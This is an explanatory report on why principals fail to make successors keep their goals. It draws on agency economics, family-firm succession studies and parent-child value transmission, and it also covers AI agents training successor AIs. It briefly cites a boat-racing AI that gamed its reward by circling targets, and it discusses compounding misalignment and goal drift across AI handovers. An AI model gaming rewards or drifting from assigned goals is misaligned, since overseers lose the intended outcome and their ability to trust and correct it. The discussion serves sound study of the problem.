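# Why capable principals still fail to make successors keep their goals

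## The claim being tested and the steps of a handover

A handover is a single transfer of the power to act from one party to another. For example, a founder gives a company to her daughter, a donor leaves money to a board of trustees, or an AI agent starts a second agent and instructs it to do part of a job. The principal is the party whose goal the other is meant to carry on, and may be a person, an institution or an AI agent. The successor is the party that takes over the power to act. Goal fidelity is how closely the successor's actual aims match those the principal meant to pass on.

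The claim tested here is that a principal who is able enough, and who cares enough, can make its successors keep its goals. It implies that when heirs break up a company, or a foundation starts funding causes its donor disliked, somebody was careless. The claim becomes true by definition if "able enough" means having whatever ability the job requires. This report therefore uses ability in the ordinary sense, in which a person who has built a large company is able, and asks whether that and real motivation are sufficient. A counterexample is a capable, motivated principal who failed for reasons that more skill or effort of the same kind would not have removed.

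*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the most ambitious version of the claim. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years.

### AI agents as principals

AI systems now do much of the work of building other AI systems, so developers face the question too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80% of the code being merged there by May 2026, and that agents were delegating hours of work to other agents. ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Leading means completing most of a task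 from a general instruction, under human supervision.

The research organisation METR examined the effect from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

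Some of this delegated work is training that shapes how a model behaves. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run the post-training of a raw model. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and writes code. It also shapes the model's alignment, or how far it shares the aims its makers intended.

An AI that builds a more capable AI is in the founder's position. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, defines successor alignment as the problem such an AI has to solve if the new system is to be aligned to it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI unable to solve this problem would have a reason not to build the successor. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as the models build their successors. Even if each model passed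 on its aims perfectly, the humans at the start of the chain would still have a problem if the first model's aims were wrong, because every successor would inherit the error.

### What a principal cannot see or write down

Economists have a general account of why delegation goes wrong between competent people. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, describes two parties. The agent chooses an action that affects both of them, and the principal fixes in advance a rule for paying the agent according to whatever the principal can observe. If both knew everything, the right rule would settle the matter. Arrow separates two ways in which they do not, hidden information and hidden action. (The insurance trade's names for them, adverse selection and moral hazard, are also common.)

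Hidden information is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not. Buyers of used cars face this problem, as buyers of horses did before them. In his *Banquet speech* at the Nobel ceremony, Akerlof (2001) recalled the trader who puts a live eel down an old horse's throat to make her lively. In a handover, the hidden information is often what the successor wants. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the political example of people with extreme views who select themselves into the bureaucracy and the courts. Similarly, an heir who wants control has good reason to talk like the founder until the founder has signed it over.

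Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe, or cannot prove to a court. *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell whether a stolen car was left unlocked by its owner or taken by an expert thief. Arrow explains that the agent's action affects the outcome without fully determining it, so the principal cannot infer the action from the outcome. A founder's favourite programme may wither because the new director neglected it or because its market disappeared, and the accounts will look much the same in either case.

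A contract is incomplete when it leaves some contingency uncovered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party meant the promise to hold if a hurricane destroyed the crop or the peas arrived rotten, although the wording looks complete. The paper gives several reasons why such gaps are normal. People fail to foresee circumstances. Thinking through and drafting every term, or enforcing a complicated one, takes more effort than it seems worth. Outsiders also cannot verify some facts.

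These reasons do not all have the same remedy, which matters for the claim. A rich and careful principal can pay for better drafting, but money helps less with a contingency that nobody has imagined, and even less with a fact that no judge could establish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to AI, where the reward function (the rule that scores an AI's behaviour in training) serves as the contract, and they call its misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one a correct reward.

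Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note a textbook solution to hidden information. If the agent is willing to bear risk and has the cash, the principal can in effect sell the project to the agent, who then keeps all the returns and so has every incentive to manage it well. This works for a principal who wants money, but founders who want a purpose carried on can seldom use it, because the sale also gives the buyer the right to abandon that purpose.

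The economic model also assumes that the principal is still around to see the results and pay accordingly. A dead founder can do neither, and an AI agent that has finished its part of a job and shut down is in much the same position.

### The five steps

Political scientists have sorted the remedies by whether they come before or after delegation. adambrown.info's notes on Kiewiet and McCubbins, *The Logic of Delegation*, list contract design and candidate screening beforehand, and monitoring and institutional checks afterwards. A principal who expects to be gone can also shape what the successor wants and decide how much power to hand over, and when. Each of these steps can fail even when the principal is competent.

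1. Choose the successor. Here the principal meets hidden information directly. Skill at judging ability is of limited help, since a very able candidate may have other aims and also be better at concealing them. The principal may have few people to choose from, especially if only family will do. And good conduct as a subordinate is weak evidence about someone who will soon have no superior.

2. Form its values. Parents, mentors and AI developers all try to change what the successor wants, so that less depends on watching it. What the successor learns, though, is what the teaching rewarded. OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points without finishing the race. No parent has anything like that degree of control over a child's rewards, and it still did not produce the intended goal.

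3. Keep or pass on control. A principal who is unsure of the successor can hold on to the deciding vote. This protects the goal for as long as the principal lives and judges well. It also has a cost, which *Popular information* (2016), the Nobel committee's plain account of contract theory, helps to explain: a right to decide strengthens its holder's incentive to invest in the enterprise and weakens the incentive of whoever lacks it. An heir who can be overruled on everything has little reason to learn the business.

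4. Write binding terms. Instructions can outlast the person who gave them, but they are incomplete. Arrow points to the cost of stating a complex contract, of understanding it and of verifying which terms apply, all of which push people towards simple ones. Simple terms tend to name what is easy to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity and independent thinking, in the example *Popular information* uses, and a trustee bound to a spending figure may meet the figure and neglect the reason for it.

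5. Have someone enforce and revise the terms. A contract that cannot say what to do in every future case must instead say who decides, which is the central idea that *Popular information* credits to the economist Oliver Hart and his collaborators. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe people who leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate later or to have a third party with better information fill them. The trouble is that the third party is an agent too, with aims and conduct that the principal cannot fully see. Whoever has the power to update the goal can also replace it.

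The steps can partly compensate for one another. A founder who has chosen a successor well can safely leave the terms loose, and a vigilant court may correct for a poor choice. A failure at one step therefore need not be fatal, and not every bad heir refutes the claim. The claim should be judged by how much of the goal survives after the other steps have taken effect.

### How losses compound

A simple model shows why the number of handovers matters. Suppose each handover preserves a fraction f of the goal, and each successor passes on only what it received. After n handovers, fⁿ of the goal remains. With f = 0.9, half the goal is gone after about seven handovers, and about 35% remains after ten. With f = 0.99, about 90% remains after ten handovers, and it takes about 69 to lose half.

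Now add a checker, who compares each successor with the original goal and repairs a share r of whatever was lost. The loss at each handover was 1 − f, and the part that survives the check is (1 − f)(1 − r), so fidelity per handover becomes

1 − (1 − f)(1 − r).

With f = 0.9 and r = 0.8 this is 0.98, which leaves about 82% after ten handovers instead of 35%.

| Arrangement | Fidelity per handover | After 3 | After 10 | After 30 |
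|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair transmission, no checker | 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| Fair transmission, checker repairs 80% | 0.98 | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| Excellent transmission, no checker | 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A checker who repaired 90% of the losses would bring the fair transmitter level with the excellent one. This is the model's most encouraging result for a capable principal, who may find it easier to arrange good checking than to find or raise a near-perfect heir. The time each column represents also depends on the principal. Ten handovers would take a family three centuries, at thirty years to a generation, while a chain of AI agents could complete them in an afternoon.

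The figures are illustrative, and 0.9 is not an estimate from any family or foundation. The arithmetic also rests on assumptions that could make the result too high or too low.

It treats losses as independent of one another. *AGI and Lock-in* relies on a similar condition when it discusses digital error correction. Redundant copies protect very well against small random faults, but if a meteor hits the computer, no way of arranging the data inside it will help. A checker who went to the same school as the successor, or learned from the same training data, may miss exactly the losses that the successor causes. The value of r for those losses is then close to zero, whatever it is on average. Shared errors also accumulate faster. If each handover shifts the goal one step in a random direction, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of n, so ten handovers move it about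 three steps away, compared with ten steps if every shift is in the same direction.

The model also reduces a goal to one number. A fidelity of 0.9 might mean that every successor keeps nine-tenths of what it received, or that nine successors in ten keep everything and the tenth keeps nothing. Under the second reading, "35% after ten" is the share of chains that still have the whole goal, and the rest have none of it. Some parts of a goal also matter more than others. A company could keep its founder's name, products and headquarters but lose the one thing she cared about.

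When family lines differ, the average rate at the first handover is a poor guide to how much of the goal lasts. Suppose half of all lines pass on the founder's goal perfectly and the other half keep 80% of it at each handover. The average at the first handover is 90%. If every line kept 90% each time, about 35% of the goal would remain after ten handovers. In this mix, about 55% remains on average, nearly all of it in the perfect lines. Anyone who studied only the lines that still held to the founder's goal would therefore conclude that handovers are much safer than they are.

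Finally, each successor can go back to the founder's own letters or deed instead of copying a predecessor. A misreading in one generation then need not pass to the next, and fidelity could stay near f however long the chain becomes. This is a strong reason to write the goals down, but the benefit depends on later readers still understanding the text and wanting to follow it.

### Less able, differently minded, or rightly changed

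Suppose a donor endows a sanatorium for tuberculosis patients, and thirty years later it treats none. The successor may have shared the donor's aim but managed the sanatorium so badly that it closed. Or a competent successor may have preferred to run a profitable spa. Or antibiotics may have emptied the wards, and the successor turned the building over to patients with other lung diseases. The sanatorium treats no tuberculosis patients in any of these cases, but only the spa is a clear failure of goal fidelity. The bad manager lacked ability, and the last successor may have done what the donor would have asked for.

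It is hard to draw a general line between drift and sensible adaptation. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses this problem for AI systems that learn new facts, and some of its tests also apply to people. One is whether the successor's wishes contradict something the principal said so clearly that any sensible listener would see the conflict. Another is whether the principal, given a short and faithful summary of what the successor now wants, would be confident that those wishes broke a rule they never wanted broken. With an AI, it may be possible to restart an earlier copy and show it the summary. When the principal is a dead donor, someone, often the successor, has to guess how they would have responded.

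Most studies of succession measure profit, share value or survival rather than fidelity to the founder's aims, because those are on record and aims are not. Profit after a change of leader is good evidence of the successor's ability, particularly when researchers compare the firm with similar ones to remove some of the luck. It is evidence of fidelity only to the extent that the founder wanted profit, and a faithful heir to a founder who put employees first might well earn less. Share value reflects what investors expect to receive. It can expose a controlling family that enriches itself at other shareholders' expense, but it may also rise when a successor drops an expensive ideal. Survival shows that the organization still exists. A foundation can last a century while funding causes its donor would have hated, and one that spent everything on its purpose and closed on schedule would count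 as not having survived.

So profits under a founder's son, whether they fall or hold steady, are not evidence of whether he kept the founder's goals. They are most relevant to choosing a successor and keeping control, where ability matters a great deal. Surveys that ask parents and children the same questions about their values come closer to measuring fidelity, although people's answers don't always match what they would do with power. With AI agents, a researcher can write the goal down beforehand, run the handover many times and look for goal drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal over time or across handovers. Even then, the researcher has to infer the agent's aim from its behaviour.

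## Choosing a successor from the family

A founder who wants to stop running her company can usually appoint a relative or hire a professional manager. She has known the relative for decades and expects loyalty. The professional comes from a much larger pool and will probably do the job better, but she knows less about what he wants and may have to monitor him. Because companies file accounts, economists can measure some effects of each choice.

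### The founder's calculation

Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer (2003) model this choice in *Family Firms*. The founder owns the whole company, and no better manager is rich enough to buy it from her. She decides who will run it and how many of her shares to sell on the stock market at the same time.

The company earns v_F under the founder's heir and v_M under the professional. The professional will take the job only if he gets at least c, the value of his next best option. The model assumes that v_M − c is larger than v_F, so he is worth hiring on business grounds alone. The founder has to weigh two losses against this gain.

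One is the amenity potential of family control, written B. This is the pleasure of seeing a child run the company that bears the family name, or the excitement of owning a newspaper or a sports team. It takes nothing from the other shareholders, and the founder enjoys it only while the family is in charge.

The other loss comes from diversion. Whoever runs the company can take some of its revenue for himself, for instance through an excessive salary or by having the company trade on bad terms with a business he owns. The law caps the share he can take at φ. The founder can reduce this further by monitoring him, but saving a share m of the revenue costs her km²/2, so each equal increase in m costs more than the last.

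If the heir takes over, the founder's total is v_F + B, however weak the law is. The family may divert money from outside shareholders, but buyers foresee this and pay less for the shares, so the family gains nothing overall. If the professional takes over, the law matters a great deal:

- When φ is at most c/v_M, he can take no more than the pay he would have demanded anyway. The founder makes up any difference with a wage, sells all her shares and ends up with v_M − c.
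- When φ is somewhat higher, he could take more than c. The founder keeps a block of shares, which gives her a reason to monitor him, and ends up with v_M − c − (k/2)(φ − c/v_M)².
- When φ is higher than c/v_M + v_M/k, monitoring him all the way down to c costs more than it saves, even if she keeps every share. He pockets a surplus, and she is left with v_M(1 − φ) + v_M²/2k.

In the middle case she also has to avoid keeping too many shares. A large owner has a strong incentive to monitor the manager once he has signed on, and a manager who expects this may refuse the job. Selling some shares commits her to monitoring him less.

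Suppose the company would earn 100 under the professional and 75 under the heir. The professional needs 10, the founder values family control at 5, and k is 200.

| Most the manager can legally divert | Founder's best terms with a manager | Her total with a manager | Her total with the heir | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Sell all shares, no monitoring | 90 | 80 | Manager |
| 30% | Keep 40% of shares and monitor | 86 | 80 | Manager |
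| 50% | Keep 80% of shares and monitor | 74 | 80 | Heir |

The choice switches when the legal limit reaches about 42%. If she valued family control at more than 15, she would choose the heir under any law. The model therefore predicts more family management where the law protects shareholders poorly, and Burkart and colleagues cite consistent evidence. Among the largest firms in 27 wealthy economies, 34% had no controlling owner in countries with good shareholder protection, compared with 16% in those with poor protection.

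So a clear-headed founder may knowingly appoint the weaker manager. But the model assumes that the heir is loyal. Only the hired manager's interests conflict with the founder's, and she gets all of B whenever a relative is in charge. A founder who wants the company to keep serving some purpose could count that purpose as part of B, but she would then be assuming that her heir will pursue it.

### The small pool

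The usual explanation for weak heirs is that families choose from very few people. If managerial talent followed a bell curve, the better of two candidates would on average be about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Talented parents may have talented children, which narrows the gap, but a founder with two children still has only two candidates, however well she judges people.

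Early evidence seemed to support this. Burkart and colleagues cite a study by Pérez-González of 162 American successions. Relatives got the top job in 38% of them and were on average nine years younger than outsiders when appointed. Return on assets fell by 16% within two years of a relative's appointment. But this comparison has a weakness, because successors aren't chosen at random. A founder might appoint her son when she expects easy years and an outsider when she expects trouble, which would make the son look better than he was. The bias could also run the other way.

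In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) studied 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies, most of them privately held, between 1994 and 2002. They used the national population register to find out who was related to whom. A relative took over in a third of cases. Before the change, the companies that chose relatives were smaller and more profitable than those that chose outsiders, with operating profits of 7.4% of assets against 6.1%.

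The researchers needed something that makes a family more likely to choose an heir but has no other effect on the company, so they used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. A relative took over in 39.0% of cases when that child was a boy and in 29.4% when it was a girl. Over 80% of the first children were born before 1980, when prenatal sex testing was not yet widespread, so chance decided which group a company fell into. The two groups of companies were alike in size, age and profitability, and their departing chiefs had the same average number of children and the same divorce rate.

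The researchers compared each company's profitability with its industry's over the three years before and the three years after the change. The companies with a first-born son did 1.20 percentage points worse on this measure. Their rate of family succession was only 9.55 percentage points higher, so if the extra family successions caused the whole difference, each one lowered profitability by 1.20/0.0955, or about 12.6 percentage points. Adjusting for size, age and earlier profitability reduces this estimate to about 9 points.

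A separate test showed a fall of 3.7 points in cases where the departing chief had died that year. It used these cases because a death usually fixes the timing of a succession without anyone choosing it. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2007), the published article, kept the summary figure of a fall of at least four percentage points in operating profitability on assets. The average company in the sample earned 6.5%, so a four-point fall would remove more than half of its operating profit.

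The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The adjusted estimate is 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16.

### Why the estimate is so large

In an ordinary regression on the same data, the decline under a family successor is only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Bennedsen and colleagues think this understates the damage, because relatives tend to take over when prospects are good and outsiders when they are worse. That is plausible, but the larger figure also has a narrower scope, because the first-child method measures the effect only at companies whose choice of successor depended on the child's sex. The estimate excludes families that would have chosen a relative, or an outsider, regardless of the child's sex.

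A family that promotes a son where it would have passed over a daughter is choosing on something other than talent, so its heirs might be unusually weak. The researchers checked this by comparing college attendance. Family successors in general were 17 percentage points less likely than outsiders to have attended college. For those appointed because the first child was a boy, the estimated gap was 31 points. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant, but the 31-point estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

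The fall was largest where one would expect good management to matter most. It was 15.7 points in industries with well-educated workers, 12.1 in fast-growing industries and 11.4 at larger companies. In industries where family successions are common, it was 5.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Families may keep management to themselves mainly in businesses where this does little harm. The first-child method gives those businesses less weight than an ordinary regression does.

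Bennedsen and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations for the fall in profits under heirs. The fall was just as large at companies with a formal board, which suggests that heirs were not simply hiding profits from the accounts. The gap between heirs and outsiders was about the same where the old chief's family still sat on the board, so takeovers by better-run firms probably don't explain it. Companies under heirs also did not fail less often, as they should have if heirs were accepting lower profits in exchange for safety, a trade many founders would welcome. Among the less profitable half of companies, those under heirs were more likely to go bankrupt or into liquidation, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

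### Heirs who have worked elsewhere

Later research from Norway suggests that the size of the pool is not the main problem. In *Underperformance in Family Successions*, Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson (2025) studied 2,400 successions at companies that stayed under family control. They divided the heirs into insiders, who had worked in the company or sat on its board for at least three years before the year they took over, and outsiders, who had not. About three-quarters of the heirs were insiders, and at least 45% of those had never held a full-time job anywhere else.

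Heirs who had worked elsewhere performed as well as hired managers, so the whole shortfall came from heirs who had risen inside the company. Sons who rose inside typically became chief executive at 38, after nearly ten years in the company. Sons who had worked elsewhere typically left at 27, worked for three other employers and came back to run the company at 35.

Both kinds of son come from the same small pool. The gap persisted among sons alone, and even among first-born sons alone. Differences in education and earlier experience as a chief executive did not explain it either. The remaining gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how many outside employers an heir had worked for and for how long.

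The most talented children may get the best outside offers, in which case working elsewhere reveals ability without creating it. A few years at another firm wouldn't necessarily turn a weak heir into a good one. Kustec and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the advice to families would be much the same, which is to let the children look for work elsewhere and pay attention to who gets hired. This partly remedies the founder's problem of hidden information, since an employer with no stake in the family has tested the candidate.

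Results from Finland are harder to reconcile with the Danish ones. *Planning for Family Succession* (Domnisoru and Miller, 2025) found no systematic underperformance when the departing chief executive's own child took over, but other relatives appeared to do worse than professionals. If only the size of the candidate pool mattered, looking beyond one's own children should help. However, children tend to take over when a chief executive retires or dies, while other relatives and professionals are more likely to step in after an earlier exit. Some of those relatives may have been emergency appointments.

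The Danish estimate, by contrast, is almost entirely about children. A first-born son raised the share of companies that passed to a child from 12.7% to 23.5% and hardly changed the share that passed to other relatives. The two studies therefore disagree about the same kind of heir. The Danish method better accounts for how successors are chosen, but it covers only families whose choice depended on a child's sex, and the average Finnish child may be a better candidate than the marginal Danish one. Until someone explains the difference, it would be rash to say that appointing a founder's own child generally lowers a company's performance by four points or more.

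Families also narrow the pool of candidates unnecessarily by favoring sons. Domnisoru and Miller found that daughters of Finnish entrepreneurs were less likely than sons to take over, although the daughters were better educated and had more experience outside the family firm. If the Norwegian result holds for women too, these families are passing over children whose background is associated with good performance.

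### Recruiting an heir in Japan

Some Japanese business families bring in a relative from outside the family by marrying a daughter to a promising manager, adopting him as a son, or both. Nearly all Japanese adoptions are of adults (79,434 of the 80,790 registered in 2000). Osamu Matsuda was a 28-year-old bank employee when he married into the family behind Suzuki Motor in 1958 and took its name. He became president twenty years later. When he chose an heir, he passed over his own son for his son-in-law, whom he considered more capable.

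*Adoptive expectations* (Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,367 listed Japanese companies from 1962 to 2000. It grouped adopted sons and sons-in-law as non-blood heirs.

| Who ran the company | Average return on assets |
|---|---|
| Founder | 7.1% |
| Non-blood heir | 5.8% |
| Blood heir | 4.6% |
| Hired manager, family still a major shareholder | 3.8% |
| Company with no founding family in control | 4.2% |

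After adjustments for industry, year, size, age and debt, non-blood heirs matched founders and beat blood heirs on return on assets. They did not differ significantly from blood heirs on share value or growth. Blood heirs did better than the Danish results would suggest, outperforming companies without a founding family on every measure. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the mere possibility of recruiting an heir helps, because it lets families pass over the least able sons, gives the others a reason to work and lets ambitious managers hope for the top job.

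Blind and Lottanti von Mandach (2015), in *Not a Coincidence*, doubt much of this. They argue that adoption after the war was mostly a way to reduce inheritance tax, and usually followed a marriage that the family had already arranged. Of the 42 successions to non-blood heirs that Mehrotra and colleagues examined closely, 40 involved a man who had married a daughter, and in about half there was no son. The company's success might also have come before the marriage, since a talented young man has more reason to marry into a thriving company than a struggling one. The analysis of results after each handover covered only 425 of 915 successions. Some of the rest lacked data, but Mehrotra and colleagues gave no reason for leaving out 117 that came within seven years of another.

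The difference between marriage and adoption matters little to a founder elsewhere, because both widen the choice of heirs. A more serious problem is that good companies may attract good sons-in-law. The Japanese data do not rule this out, so they show that a recruited heir can do very well, but not how much of his success is his own doing.

Recruitment also brings back the problem that kinship was meant to solve. One daughter facing such a marriage told an ethnographer that adopted husbands were necessary but "can never be fully trusted" because they were outsiders. Not every capable ruler manages to choose on merit, either. Mehrotra and colleagues cite second-century Rome, where several emperors took power as the adopted sons of their predecessors. Marcus Aurelius, a philosopher and one of the ablest of these emperors, could not bear to disinherit his own son Commodus, whose reign of terror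 ended in assassination.

### Whether heirs keep the founder's aims

None of these researchers asked founders what they wanted and then checked whether their heirs did it. In Denmark, the lower profits under family successors may often have come from less ability rather than different aims. Only 15% of the Danish family successors had recently been chief executive of another company, compared with 29% of the outsiders.

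The Norwegian results hint that the heirs whose companies earn the least may also stay closest to their parents' methods. Kustec and colleagues propose that heirs who grow up in the business absorb their parents' beliefs about how to run it and find it hard to think differently. Heirs who had worked elsewhere changed more. They expanded faster and borrowed more, and turnover among employees and managers was higher around the time they took over. If the researchers are right, growing up in the business may help preserve a founder's methods and also lower the company's returns. But they inferred the heirs' beliefs from their careers rather than measuring them, and an heir can keep a parent's methods without sharing her purpose.

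How much this evidence counts against the claim that ability and motivation are enough depends on what the founder wanted. A founder who knowingly gives up some profit to put her daughter in charge has achieved her goal. The Danish families behind the first-child estimate are harder to defend. They would have hired an outsider if their first child had been a girl, so family management can't have been essential to them. If they mainly wanted a thriving company, they chose badly by their own standards. Still, a founder willing to consider outsiders could have chosen better in those cases. A stronger counterexample would be a founder who chose the best person she could find, taught him well and still saw him abandon her purpose.

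### How many family firms last three generations

People who advise family businesses often say that 30% survive to the second generation and 13% to the third. The numbers come from a single 1987 study by John Ward, who traced 200 Illinois manufacturers through business records from 1924 to 1984. According to Family Business Magazine's *A critical look at 'survival' statistics*, the research is accurate but usually misstated.

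Part of the error comes from confusing "through" with "to" or "until". *Family Business Survival*, from the Family Business Consulting Group, which Ward co-founded, explains that 30% of the firms lasted through the second generation, which is a good deal longer than lasting to it. Oregon State University likewise describes the 13% as firms that lasted through the third. The confusion is understandable because the publisher's-style summary of Ward in *Keeping the Family Business Healthy* has fewer than a third surviving "until the second generation". On the corrected reading, more than four in ten of the firms that lasted through the second generation also lasted through the third.

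The definition of survival matters more, because the figures count only firms that the family still led and controlled. A family would count as a failure if it sold to a competitor at a good price, handed the company to its employees, or closed it in an orderly way as its industry disappeared. Of the 200 manufacturers, 20% were still independent and trading under the same name at the end of the period, whoever owned them.

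The sixty years included the Depression and a world war, which would have closed many manufacturers under any kind of ownership, so the figures can't show how much of the loss was due to succession. Family Business Consulting Group says later research around the world has replicated the figures, but they measure how long families kept their companies, not whether successors kept the founders' goals. A founder who always meant her employees to have the business, and whose children gave it to them, would be counted among the 87%.

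## How far children take on their parents' values

A founder who leaves her company to her daughter is usually counting on having passed on her goals while raising her. Parents seem well placed to do this, since most care a great deal how their children turn out, live with them for nearly two decades and have authority over them for most of that time. Economists have measured how closely children's values resemble their parents' by giving both the same questions or the same choices.

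### Parents and children on the same scale

*The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2008) used a large German household survey. About 3,330 children and both their parents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. A similar number said how far they agreed with three statements about trusting other people. The children were 25 on average, and about 40% lived apart from both parents. In earlier experiments, answers to these questions had predicted how people behaved with real money at stake.

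When both parents were one standard deviation more willing to take risks than the average parent, their child was about 0.32 standard deviations above the average child. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) For trust the figure was 0.40, and mothers mattered more than fathers. These associations are clear, but the parents' answers accounted for only 7% of the differences between children in risk-taking and 12% in trust.

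Children also resembled their parents in fairly specific ways. For example, children's willingness to take risks with money followed their parents' attitude to financial risk more closely than their parents' attitude to risk in driving or sport. This is mildly encouraging for a founder, who wants to pass on particular aims rather than a general temperament.

*Economic Preferences across Generations and Family Clusters* (Chowdhury, Sutter and Zimmermann, 2022) reports paid experiments with 542 families in rural Bangladesh, including 907 children aged 6 to 16. Each person chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, and decided how to divide rewards with an anonymous stranger. The parents and about half of the children also picked one of six gambles. In the results, a correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

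| Trait | Mother and child | Father and child | Siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Willingness to take risks | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Altruism | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Selfishness | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Spite | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The spiteful participants always chose whatever left the stranger with least, even when that meant getting less themselves. Spite ran in families far more strongly than anything else, but the link between mother and child weakened by about 30% when the researchers accounted for how common spite was in the rest of the village. Altruism, which a charitable founder would most like to pass on, hardly ran in families, though the study defined it strictly and only 7% of the children met the definition.

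### What a correlation means for a founder

Most of these correlations are below 0.25, so 0.3 is a generous figure for anything except spite. Suppose a founder is two standard deviations above average in her commitment to a purpose, which puts her ahead of about 98% of people. With a correlation of 0.3, her child will on average be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If later descendants resemble her only through their own parents, her grandchild will on average be 0.18 standard deviations above it, and her great-grandchild 0.05.

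Individual children vary widely around these averages. If commitment follows a bell curve, about 7% of such founders' children will be at least as committed as the founder, and about 26% will be less committed than the average person.

A correlation between parents' and children's values measures whether differences between families persist, not how many children share a value. If nearly every parent and child in a sample believed in honest dealing, the correlation could be close to zero even though almost all the children agreed with their parents. The parent-child example is therefore discouraging mainly for founders with unusual aims.

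Measurement error makes parents and children look less alike than they are, because people don't answer the same question the same way every time. If only 60% of the variation in answers reflected lasting differences between people, an observed correlation of 0.3 would imply a true one of 0.5. A founder who really was two standard deviations above average would then have children averaging 1.0 and grandchildren averaging 0.5, a much slower decline than a correlation of 0.3 would produce.

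The other parent matters as well. In the German data, a mother two standard deviations above average in risk-taking, with an average husband, would have a child about 0.33 standard deviations above average. If her husband took risks as readily as she did, the figure would be 0.64. People tend to marry those with similar attitudes, and Dohmen and colleagues found this even among newlyweds. The simple correlation between one parent and a child therefore includes some of the other parent's influence. If a founder's husband doesn't share her purpose, their child is likely to resemble her less than that correlation suggests.

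Shared surroundings can also make family members alike without any teaching at home. To test this, Dohmen and colleagues matched children at random with other people's parents from the same region. These pairs showed some likeness, but much less than real families. A founder's surroundings can help pass on her values only while those surroundings last, and an heir who moves abroad may lose that help. If the surroundings do last, they also influence her grandchildren directly, and the grandchildren will resemble her more than one would expect from the figure of 0.18.

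### A model of parents' effort

These studies describe ordinary families, and few parents set out to teach a particular attitude to gambling. A founder determined to pass on her values might do better. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) gives the standard economic account of what she could achieve. In its model, parents love their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences, a limitation Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". They therefore want their children to share their values, and try to bring this about by spending time with them and choosing neighbourhoods and schools.

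Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, give a compact version with two possible values and one parent per child. The parent chooses an effort τ, which is also the probability that teaching at home succeeds. If it fails, the child copies an adult picked at random. When a share q of adults hold the parent's value, the chance that the child ends up with it is

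τ + (1 − τ)q,

and the chance of failure is (1 − τ)(1 − q).

Let ΔV be how much better the parent thinks it is to have a child who shares the value. If effort τ lowers the parent's utility by τ²/2, the parent's best choice is τ = (1 − q)ΔV. Parents try harder when they care more, and less hard when the value is already common, because other adults will probably pass it on anyway. The results below use ΔV = 0.8.

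| Adults who hold the value | Parent's effort (τ) | Child holds the value | Child does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 91% | 9% |

The parent with the rare value tries nine times as hard to pass it on as the parent with the common one, but is still much more likely to fail. Most founders with a distinctive purpose are in the same position as the first parent, because few of the adults their children meet will share that purpose.

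Under this simple cost formula, a parent who cared enough could be certain of passing on a value. Bisin and Verdier's general model rules that out by assuming that the cost of effort rises without limit as success approaches certainty. Suppose each further unit of effort costs τ/(1 − τ) and no other adult shares the parent's value. A parent who cares just enough to reach a 50% chance of success would have to care ten times as much to reach 91%, and about a hundred times as much to reach 99%.

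The model therefore assumes, without proof, that some chance of failure always remains. The assumption is reasonable because no parent controls everyone a child will meet and admire, and heavy pressure can put a child off the parent's values. But a founder can't use the model to work out how large her own risk is.

It does show that a value can last in a society without being secure in any particular family. Suppose half the population holds each value and both groups care equally, as in the middle row of the table. In every generation, 30% of children abandon their parent's value, and equal numbers switch in each direction, so both values last indefinitely. Yet only about a third of families keep the same value through three handovers. A founder needs her own heirs to keep her value, so its survival in the wider society is little help to her.

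### Whether trying harder helps
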